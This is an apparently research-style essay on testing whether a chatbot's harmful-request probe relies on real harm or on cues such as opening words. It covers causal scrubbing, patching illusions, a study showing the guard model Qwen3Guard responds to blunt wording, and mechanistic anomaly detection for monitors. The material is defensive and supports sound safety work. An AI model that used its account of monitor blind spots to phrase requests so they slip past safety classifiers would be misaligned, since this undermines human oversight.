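An interchange intervention performs the same operation as activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. What they add is an explicit algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. The researchers first propose what the network computes and which part of it holds each intermediate value. They then make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

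IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i]

The sum runs over all N swaps, and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that fails this test even though its outputs are all correct. The network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. One internal unit holds 0.94a − 0.34b and the other holds 0.34a + 0.94b. The network answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

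The natural guess that the first unit stores a and the second stores b fails one of the 16 possible swaps of the first unit. If the guess were right, replacing that unit's value on the input (0, 1) with its value on (1, 1) would make the network answer "true", as if both inputs were 1. But the new value is 0.60 and the second unit still holds 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too low. The other 15 swaps come out as predicted, so the unit's IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that answered "false" after every swap would score 12/16.

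The guess was wrong about where the network stores its inputs. If the researchers rotate the pair of unit values by 20 degrees, each new coordinate holds exactly one input and every swap works. In larger networks, they search for such rotations automatically. A low score may therefore mean that they looked in the wrong place, not that the network computes something else.

Even a perfect score on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may not rule out a shortcut. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. They found a part of the model that seemed to represent whether the first word implied the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and its IIA was 100%. Further analysis showed that this part consisted of separate representations of the two words. Similarly, something that looks like a representation of harm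 could be a record of particular words from which later layers compute the answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that incompatible algorithms can all reach an IIA of 100% on the same small network.

### Two hundred swaps in the harmful-request probe

Suppose the company finds two candidate representations, R and C, in a middle layer of its chatbot. R seems to record harm, and C seems to record the opening words. The company writes requests in which harm and the opening words vary independently, keeps those that the probe classifies correctly, and makes two kinds of swap. In both, the replacement comes from a harmless request that begins with "Give instructions for".

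| Swap | Inserted into | Prediction if the probe uses harm | As predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 harmful requests with other openings | Output changes from flag to pass | 92 |
| C | 100 harmless requests with other openings | Output remains pass | 96 |

What each swap can reveal depends on which requests receive it. If R really recorded the opening words, the first swap would give a harmful request the telltale opening, and the probe would keep flagging it. The company inserts C into harmless requests because the probe already flags the harmful ones, so any upward push from the opening words would not show in those.

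The accuracy is 188/200 = 0.94. It would still be 0.5 if neither swap affected the probe, since the prediction for C is that nothing changes, so the company should report the two rates separately. The 92% is good evidence that, on these requests, the output usually depends on R (claim 1) and R usually follows harm when the opening words suggest the opposite (claim 2).

The 12 exceptions are relevant to claim 3, that no other path can change the output. In eight cases, the probe still flagged a harmful request after the company had replaced R. R may hold only part of what the chatbot has computed about harm, a separate path may respond to alarming words, or the swap may have produced a combination of states that no real request would. If seven of the eight requests mention a weapon, a path that responds to alarming words is the most likely explanation, and the company can test it by swapping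 the representation of those words.

The other four exceptions are more serious because the opening words alone made the probe flag a harmless request, so Claim 3 is false for those four. With so few swaps, the true rate for requests like these could be as high as about 9%. The company might still accept a weaker claim, such as that the opening words seldom decide the output, but it should then say how often they do.

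Next the company sets R to its average in every request. If R were the only source of information about harm, the probe's AUC should fall to 0.5. If it falls only to 0.80, something else in the score still tends to separate harmful from harmless requests, but the AUC doesn't show whether its effect is large enough to change the probe's outputs. For example, R might add 2 points to the score of a harmful request and subtract 2 from a harmless one, with the threshold at 0, while everything else together never moves the score by more than half a point. Those smaller effects could rank every request correctly when R is fixed, giving an AUC of 1, without ever changing an output when R is left alone.

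The company therefore needs to measure how far the other paths move the score and compare this with the margin that R provides. The four flips show that the other paths' effect sometimes exceeds that margin. Even a small effect can matter when the margin is small. If R lowers an ambiguous request's score by only 0.3 points, an extra half point from the opening words is enough to flag it.

Removing a suspected cue gives weaker evidence than these swaps because other features may supply the same information. This may have happened when Fomin removed the features that his retention metric flagged.

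### Testing a whole explanation

Swapping one representation at a time can miss an influence that several parts of the network share. In causal scrubbing, the researchers state a complete explanation of a behaviour and then randomise everything that, according to the explanation, shouldn't matter. For the probe, the explanation might be that the request determines R, R records harm, and R alone determines the output. The test then goes as follows:

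1. Take a request and note whether it is harmful and what the probe's output is.
2. Replace R with its value on a random request that is harmful if the first one is, and harmless if it isn't.
3. Replace everything else that feeds into the score with its value on any random request.
4. Compare the new output with the original one, and repeat for many requests.

If the explanation is right, the outputs stay the same. If they change, either R doesn't record harm or something outside R affects the score.

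The result depends heavily on which requests are used. In the company's original 600, every harmful request has the telltale opening. If R actually records the opening words, replacing its value with one from another harmful request changes nothing, and the false explanation passes. With equal numbers of each combination of harmfulness and opening, half the replacements would come from a request with the other kind of opening, so half the outputs would change. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, so testing a network's internals still requires cases where the features differ.

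Redwood Research first applied the method to a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The method scores an explanation on a scale from 0%, the network's performance with randomly shuffled labels, to 100%, its normal performance. An explanation that covered two of the team's three claims about the network scored 88% or 84%, depending on which two, and adding the third claim lowered the score to 72%. The team concluded that the explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong. For a second network, which continues repeated patterns in text, a simple explanation scored 35%. The team raised this to 86% by allowing information to flow along more paths.

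These experiments suggest that missing paths are common even in very small networks. One of the researchers later wrote that nobody had produced a highly faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and advised judging work on model internals by how well it performs on practical tasks. The company's problem is narrower than Redwood Research's, because the company has to explain only one yes-or-no output. But the output of a probe on a large chatbot can still depend on anything the chatbot computes in earlier layers, so claim 3 is likely to be the hardest to establish.

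There is also no agreed threshold for accepting an explanation. Causal scrubbing allows only replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is true, but in practice researchers accept explanations that lose some performance. For a safety proxy, it matters which cases account for the loss. If an explanation of the probe left 28% unexplained, as the bracket explanation did, the loss could be harmless noise on every request or complete failure on one type of attack.

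### A guard that responds to explicitness

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports the most informative recent intervention on a safety classifier, which found a failure in the safeguard model Qwen3Guard. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had each rewritten so that there were indirect, direct and blunt versions. Two language models checked that the versions made the same request, and two people confirmed this.

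Karne then calculated the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and the indirect versions, using half of the requests. He added this difference, in varying amounts, to the activations for indirect requests in the other half that a chatbot had been willing to answer. The text that the guard received stayed the same. For comparison, he repeated the test with three other directions:

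- the same direction without the component that lay along the guard's own harm direction, which is the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests on average
- a direction calculated from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests
- a random direction

The table gives the share of requests the guard flagged. A push of 1 equals the average difference between an indirect and a blunt request.

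| Size of push | Explicitness | Explicitness without harm component | Explicitness from harmless requests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't simply reacting to a disturbance. Its verdict depends on something that goes with blunt wording, which is evidence against claim 2 for any representation that carries this effect. The third column, which bears on claim 3, shows that removing the harm component left about half the effect of a half-sized push. With that component removed, a full push raised the flag rate to 85% but hardly moved the guard's harm reading. Inspecting only the harm direction would have missed a path that could change most of the verdicts.

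The direction Karne calculated from harmless requests was nearly as effective. This weakens the objection that blunt wording is legitimate evidence because an indirect request leaves more room for an innocent reading. But all the steered requests in this test were harmful, so each additional flag was correct. Steering harmless requests along the same direction would show whether bluntness also causes false alarms.

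Karne describes the result as consistent with his other findings, not proof of them. The result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing a single direction can leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations. Still, a half-sized push is well within the range that ordinary rewording produces, so the guard probably responds to explicitness in normal use too.

### When the model's own notion of harm is wrong

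Suppose the probe fully satisfies claims 1 and 3, so that it uses R and nothing else. The company would know how the probe works, but R is only the chatbot's own estimate of harm. Whether a request is really harmful depends on what someone could do with the answer, which depends on materials, skills and intentions outside the network. No swap inside the network can establish that R follows these facts, so the company has to compare R with verdicts about real-world harm.

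Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues projected the last token's state onto a single direction and tested how well the result predicted a model's verdicts on image pairs and the correct labels. At the layer where patching that token became effective, it predicted the verdicts, including the wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.995. Its AUC for the correct labels never rose above about 0.75 to 0.82. A monitor based on this direction would track the model's real decision and so reproduce its mistakes.

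In Karne's experiment, the guard's harm reading was itself sensitive to wording. A half-sized push towards explicitness raised it by 2.4 standard deviations, and the direction from harmless requests raised it by 2.5. A probe that relied only on this reading would have a simple, faithful mechanism and still respond to the cue.

If the developers of the chatbot in the running example used the same collection of harmful requests in its safety training, the chatbot might likewise have learned to treat "Give instructions for" as part of what makes a request harmful. The 200 swaps could reveal this because they separate harm from the opening words. But they wouldn't show that R responds to the paid writers' plain style, because the company has no requests that vary it.

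Tracing R backwards can help find cues that nobody has listed. If the company patches earlier positions one at a time, it might find that R depends mostly on the phrase where the writer states a purpose. It could then write harmful requests that state no purpose and harmless requests that state an alarming purpose, and have the panel judge them. Mechanistic evidence can help the company decide which separating cases to look for, but it still needs the panel's verdicts on them.

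### From the tested cases to the cases in use

Philosophers of medicine have long argued about what knowledge of mechanisms adds to statistics. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in the health sciences need both evidence that the supposed cause and effect go together and evidence of a mechanism that could connect them. Critics reply that epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions without knowing the mechanism. A randomised trial, for example, can show that a drug works before anyone knows how.

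The critics' view fits cues that researchers can change directly. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for text features associated with a classifier predicting some label too often. Something else in those texts could be responsible, so it rewrites each text without the feature, checks that the feature is gone, and measures how much the classifier's probability changes. This provides causal evidence about the classifier without requiring knowledge of its internals.

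Russo and Williamson's view is more persuasive when nobody can run the decisive test on outputs. The company can't tell from its 600 agreements why the probe's score matched the panel's verdict, and it needs to know that to judge whether the two will still match in a different population.

But using a mechanism to predict what will happen elsewhere raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from rats to people, toxicologists need to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. If they had to study the mechanism fully in people to establish this, they would not need the rat study. Claim 4 raises the same problem. If the company had to repeat all its tests on the cookery schools' requests, it would gain nothing from having run them on the original ones.

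Steel answers that researchers can concentrate on the stages where the two populations are likely to differ, especially late ones, because an earlier difference that affects the outcome should show up there. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. By comparing how the livers of rats, mice and people process it, toxicologists could judge that rats were the better guide to the danger for people, without exposing anyone to it in a trial.

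Unlike the toxicologists, the company can intervene on the probe as often as it likes. It can check claims 1 and 3 on the schools' requests without consulting the panel, since these claims concern only how the output responds to internal changes. For example, it could take 1,000 random requests from the schools, keep R fixed in each, and replace the representation of the opening words with one from a request that opens differently. This would take a few minutes of computation instead of 1,000 hours of expert time. If no output changed, the earlier formula would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on how often such a swap changes the output for the schools' requests.

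Claim 2 still needs verdicts, because only the panel can say whether R is high for the schools' harmful requests and low for their harmless ones. Steel's advice about late stages is less helpful here. Suppose some students write in a language that the chatbot barely understands, and R stays low whatever they ask. Claims 1 and 3 would pass, because the probe would still depend on R and no other path would affect it. But a low R for a harmful request in that language would look just like a low R for a recipe, so the company would have to choose requests in that language for the panel even if the inside of the probe looked normal.

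The patching results above have a similar restriction. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues could intervene only on pairs that a model had judged correctly, which left between 15 and 25 of the 60 image pairs. The shift from early evidence to the last token may also occur when a model gets the verdict wrong, but these interventions don't test that. A company that selected its cases the same way would learn how its probe succeeds, but would have to assume that the same mechanism operates on harder requests.

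Even if the requests stay the same, claim 4 can fail because the network changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends repeating the causal tests whenever researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder, because the relation between a feature and a concept is specific to one trained version. It also recommends tying each autoencoder to the exact model version on which they tested it. The same reasoning applies to the company's probe. If an update to the chatbot moves information about harm to another layer or direction, the probe's old weights may still give a plausible score, but the 200 swaps would be evidence about a network no longer in use.

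## Can mechanistic evidence mislead in the same way?

The company's 200 swaps supported the explanation that a representation of harm usually determines its probe's output. But several explanations can fit the same internal measurements, just as several rules can fit the same 600 requests. If the opening words determine the output under one of those explanations, the company hasn't ruled out the shortcut.

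### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can list all the explanations that fit a large network, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained these networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

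To explain such a network, researchers have to identify the algorithm it follows and the units that carry out each step. Some first look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then work out what its units compute. Others first propose an algorithm and then swap internal states between inputs to find units that match its steps. The team tried both approaches on the XOR network.

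| Question | Answers that fit |
|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the output? | 85 circuits, all without error |
| What do the units in a circuit compute? | About 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where does the network carry out an algorithm? | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

A reading assigns each unit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the unit's activity. Each of the 159 placements matched its algorithm on every swap. In total, the team found 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of which contradict one another about the algorithm or its location.

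Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

### From toy networks to language models

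These counts don't carry over directly to a chatbot. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little data to fit, whereas a company can run swaps on thousands of varied requests. The number of explanations also fell as the team trained networks on more functions at once, up to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. A language model performs many tasks, so there may be fewer rival explanations of each one.

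There is some evidence in the other direction. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which were only three units wide. They found 3,209 circuits that worked. The whole network must have at least that many if its earlier layers contain at least one. The team accepts that the problem might disappear in much larger models but argues that someone would have to show why.

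Redundancy is one reason it might persist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose the company's probe flags a request if it is harmful or has the telltale opening. For a harmful request with that opening, removing either representation alone leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who removed only the opening words might wrongly conclude that they never matter. For overdetermination, the paper proposes more targeted interventions, such as removing both representations and then restoring one at a time.

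### Matching a network that can't do the task

Researchers seldom know in advance where a network stores a value, so they search for a transformation of its activations that makes the swaps work. Geiger and colleagues searched among rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible transformation, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they prove that, under five assumptions, such a search can match any network perfectly with any algorithm that solves the same task. The two strongest assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has internal states that lead to each possible output.

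The proof works because the transformation can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a distinct state in a layer, a sufficiently complicated transformation can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and set the internal state to one that produces that answer. The researchers would then credit the network with a computation that came from their own search. The harm rule and the opening-words rule give the same outputs on the company's 600 requests, so if the theorem's other assumptions hold, a flexible enough search could match the probe to either rule on those requests.

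Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, where the right answer is the recipient's name. Flexible transformations matched an algorithm for this task perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

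Rotations followed the models' real performance more closely, which is a reason to prefer them. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally, and strong evidence suggests that models store some concepts in ways that no rotation can isolate. A company that allows only rotations may therefore miss a real representation, but if it allows any transformation, it may find one that isn't there.

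To reduce the second risk, the company should search for R on one set of requests and run its swaps on requests from other sources. When Sutter and colleagues tested a transformation on sentences with names that were not used in the search, its accuracy was low, so it had partly memorised the names.

The company should also repeat the whole search on a copy of the chatbot with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of control and takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If the company's search also scores 94% on the random copy, the same score on the real chatbot is no evidence about what the probe uses.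 According to the paper, this test is a low bar, because an explanation that passes may not be the only one that fits.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a search restricted to single directions can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and computes

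output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit passes x to the output, so the output always equals x. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the state from x = 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. This raises both units by 2, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x with 5, but the third unit, which normally carries x, still holds the old value of 1.

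The same thing could happen with the harm probe. Suppose its score is c + d and it flags any request that scores above 0.5. Here c is 1 if the request has the telltale opening and 0 otherwise, while d is 0 for every ordinary request. A third number, h, is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but it doesn't affect the score. The company takes a harmful request with the telltale opening and patches in the state from a harmless one, along the direction that weights h and d equally. Both h and d fall by 2, so the score drops from 1 to −1 and the probe stops flagging the request. On ordinary requests the probe responds only to the opening words, but the patch makes it look as though removing the harm changed the verdict. Patching h alone or d alone would reveal the mistake, because neither would change the score.

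Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task with two names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means no preference remained on average. Patching along one direction in a layer's internal units reduced the preference by 46.7%. After the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all of those units slightly increased the preference.

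The method can also succeed. A direction in the model's main stream of activations, to which every layer adds its results, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. After removal of the part that the relevant later components don't read, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of x. When the ineffective part of that direction is removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

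That calculation depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short, but Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching requires a direction of length 1. If we restore that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small example therefore can't show whether the removal test is reliable. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions in the layer affect the output.

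Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The suspect patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and they take this to mean that the patch failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the choice of name, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway just as well as an active one. But the company wants to know what its probe relies on for ordinary requests, so a patch that works through a dormant pathway would mislead it, whether or not we call that an illusion.

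### Cues that nobody suspects

The swaps and patches all begin with a candidate representation. To find a cue that nobody suspects, a company might turn to post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute for a model after its training. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

- feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced the output
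- concept activation, which estimates how strongly the output depends on a chosen concept
- training point ranking, which lists the training examples that influenced the output most

The team planted cues in partly artificial datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what the cue was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also indicated a cue in models that didn't rely on one. If the company highlighted the words that most affected its probe's score, it could likewise miss a cue the probe relied on or identify one it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded more favourably that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposed a common scale for comparing them.

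Sparse autoencoders, which came into wide use later, have an advantage here because they produce a list of features before anyone suspects a particular shortcut. Fomin's search for features that depended on a single dataset worked this way, but he hadn't planted a cue, so we can't infer from his result how often the method would find one.

Features that seem meaningful may also be artefacts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and others in which the features often failed to generalise. An automated audit therefore needs a second step that tests each suspected cue. The company could use sparse-autoencoder features to suggest cues, then test them with rewriting like UNMASK's, as long as the rewriting leaves the harm intact.

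### A heart drug with a second path

In a well-known medical case, a plausible mechanism misled people about an outcome. After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often produce extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives Howick's account of why these seemed dangerous. An extra beat occurs before the chamber has filled, so it pumps too little blood, and extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

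The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, it gave flecainide, encainide or a placebo to 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths on both drugs than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped giving them. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality. Rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the drugs as without them, but were more often fatal with the drugs.

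A drug's effect on survival has two parts:

total effect = effect through fewer extra beats + effect through everything else the drug does

The argument for the drugs concerned only the first part. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains that these drugs block sodium channels, which heart cells use to pass on electrical signals. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and remaining areas of poor blood supply. The second path was evidently the drugs' action on a damaged heart. Better evidence that extra beats are dangerous could not have limited the harm from that path. In the four-claim standard for the harm probe, this violates claim 3, that no other path can change the output.

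The investigators could detect the second path's effect without knowing the path existed, because a count of deaths includes the effects of every path. In the same way, new panel verdicts can reveal a probe's errors even if the company has never thought of the path that causes them.

Readers usually take Howick's account of the case to show that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. Holman argues that the case doesn't support a general ranking because it involved massive sponsorship bias from the pharmaceutical industry. His objection is reasonable, since commercial interests may have made the mechanism look better supported than it was. But even impartial evidence for the first path would not have ruled out the second.

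*Reappraising Use of Flecainide* points out that guidelines also extended the trial's warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. The caution may have been sensible, but it rested on the assumption that the harmful mechanism operated in patients unlike those in the trial.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One response to these rival explanations is to accept them all. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the system.

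For a safety proxy, the predictions have to hold in the cases where the proxy is used. Explanations that fit every test so far could still predict different outputs for the cookery schools' requests, so the pragmatic standard works here only if the company tests the explanations on similar requests.

Agreement among several methods is another possible safeguard. Méloux and colleagues discuss a framework from cognitive neuroscience in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy as it passes more kinds of test. As with several kinds of label for deception, agreement helps less if the methods could share an error. A linear probe, a search among rotations and a steering direction all depend on the assumption that the network represents harm along straight directions, so their agreement would be weak evidence for that assumption. A rewriting test on the original text doesn't depend on it.

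The strongest reply is that the company only needs to know that, in every explanation that survives its tests, the output depends on harm and the opening words can't change the output. Those explanations could differ in other details, so the company doesn't need a unique one.

Méloux and colleagues list enough explanations of a second XOR network to try out this argument. Starting from algorithms, they found that four of 56 candidate formulas fitted, and that these could be placed in the network in 12 ways. The placements differ on which unit records whether at least one input is 1, but all 12 use the same first-layer unit to record whether both inputs are 1. If the company were interested only in whether both inputs are 1, it would not need to choose among the placements.

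The argument is weaker for explanations that start from circuits. The team lists 24 readings of one circuit in this network. In 12 of them, the unit just mentioned records whether both inputs are 1, but in the other 12 a different unit does. Each unit's activity falls into separate ranges for inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s, so a researcher can draw the dividing line on either side of the middle range.

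Two of the 24 readings differ only in the last step, which involves two units, P and Q. In the first reading, the output depends only on P and reverses it, while in the second, it depends only on Q and copies it. Both readings fit because P and Q have opposite values for all four possible inputs. If P were low for harmful requests and Q were high for the telltale opening, the first reading would describe a sound probe and the second a shortcut. Not every reading that fits would then make the output depend on harm, so the company couldn't use the argument.

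These readings only had to fit the activity that ordinary inputs produce. A swap could give P and Q the same value, which no ordinary input does, and so show which one the output follows. The argument that uniqueness isn't needed is therefore sound, but how often its condition holds depends on how demanding the tests are.

Méloux and colleagues could list every surviving explanation for XOR, but the company can't do that for a chatbot. Instead, it can take the best cue-based explanation it can think of and find a swap for which that explanation and the harm explanation predict different results. Half of its 200 swaps tested the opening words this way. If those words alone decided the output, all 100 harmless requests should have changed from pass to flag, but only four did.

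## Can a monitor tell whether a proxy is agreeing for the usual reason on a new case?

The company's 200 swaps show how its probe worked on the requests the company chose, but the probe may work differently on the next request from a cookery school. The company could check each new output instead of certifying the probe once. It would accept the output if the probe reached it in the same way as on trusted requests, and otherwise send the request to the panel. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires less understanding than the four-claim standard, because nobody has to identify the unusual process or even describe the usual one.

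### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.

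The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts only images. The images are a proxy, and they mislead the owner if a robber leaves a fake or tampers with the cameras. The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the cameras show the diamond because it is really there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts images of the diamond on this set. It isn't enough that developers trained the model to match reality, since this leaves out how the model does it.
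3. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear in a new situation, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, assume that the diamond may be gone.

Suppose the explanation for the unchanging image on the trusted set is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image still doesn't change, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A model that predicts the image correctly presumably has to account for the swap, so its prediction should arise in a different way than on the trusted set.

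The first step is hard because it requires a trusted set. The company's 600 requests would not qualify, because the probe may have matched the panel on all of them by responding to the opening words. If so, the opening words are the usual reason, and the monitor would raise no alarm when the probe flagged "Give instructions for baking rye bread" because of them. The monitor would be more useful for the probe that passed most of the 200 swaps. That probe usually relied on harm, so the monitor might catch the rare requests on which the opening words decide the output.

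### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that differ from trusted ones. It may therefore flag a recipe request full of spelling mistakes even if the model processes it in the usual way, and miss a normal-looking request that the model processes unusually. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for differences in the model's processing instead.

Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, such as the probe's score, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference

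f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same factors that make f vary on the trusted set. If a request scores 3 points above average and the probe's representation of harm accounts for 2.8 of them, the reason is mostly the usual one. If it accounts for only 0.4, something else produced the rest.

A simpler method is to look for unusual activations, but ARC researcher Neyman (2023) describes two problems with it in *Heuristic Arguments*. The method treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some hardly affect the output, and it may miss an anomaly that isn't a linear function of the activations. ARC would instead look for features that causally explain the model's success on the trusted set, such as the product of three activations. It would then try to predict the output on the new input from those features alone, and flag the input if they weren't sufficient.

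ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when it proposed this. It was trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that later information can overturn, and considered causal scrubbing another possible basis for a definition. It also thought there was a good chance that the explanations would be impossible to find.

### Several reasons for the same output

A model may predict the diamond for many reasons, and the best explanation of its behaviour on the trusted set may include tampering as an unlikely one. ARC first considers a simple case in which N separate reasons account for shares p₁ to p_N of the trusted cases, adding up to 1. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the owner is confident that the bad ones together account for no more than a small share ε. A set S of reasons might then contain all the good ones if

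sum of pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ 1 − ε

A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it. The method therefore doesn't need a unique explanation.

Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%, so a set of reasons must cover at least 99% of those cases. The first two reasons together cover 99.9%, so the monitor flags any new case that arises for the third. It passes cases that arise for the second reason, because the first and third cover only 90.1%. If the owner were less sure of the trusted set and chose an ε of 10%, the threshold would drop to 90% and the monitor would flag those cases too.

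The method can fail when a behaviour has many small causes. With 200 equally common reasons, each accounts for 0.5% of cases. At an ε of 1%, the monitor could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every case, including all the trusted ones. ARC gives a similar example with a billion reasons and suggests a smaller ε as one solution. But by the 3/n rule, supporting an ε of 0.4% would take about 750 independent trusted cases, and someone would have to check both each output and the reason behind it.

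### Predicting disagreement with a slower model

A simpler version of the problem, called safe distillation, avoids having to say which reasons are good. People trust a slow model T, which reasons at length before answering. Developers train a fast model U to give the same answers, but worry that U will behave differently once it is in use. The monitor must detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, in about the time U takes and without running T. In the running example, T corresponds to the panel and U to the probe.

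An anomaly now has an exact definition, but detecting one is difficult. If the answers are yes or no, a monitor that always correctly predicted whether U and T disagree would provide T's answers with about as much computation as U, because its users could reverse U's answer whenever it raised an alarm. Such a monitor is conceivable if U works out the right answer internally and then gives another, but not if U never computes the right answer. If the chatbot's activations contained no information about harm, no monitor that read only those activations could work out what the panel would rule.

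An imperfect monitor could still help. Suppose the probe disagrees with the panel on 0.1% of a million daily requests, and the monitor flags 1% of all requests, including 90% of the disagreements. The panel would review 10,000 requests a day, and 100 disagreements would remain instead of 1,000.

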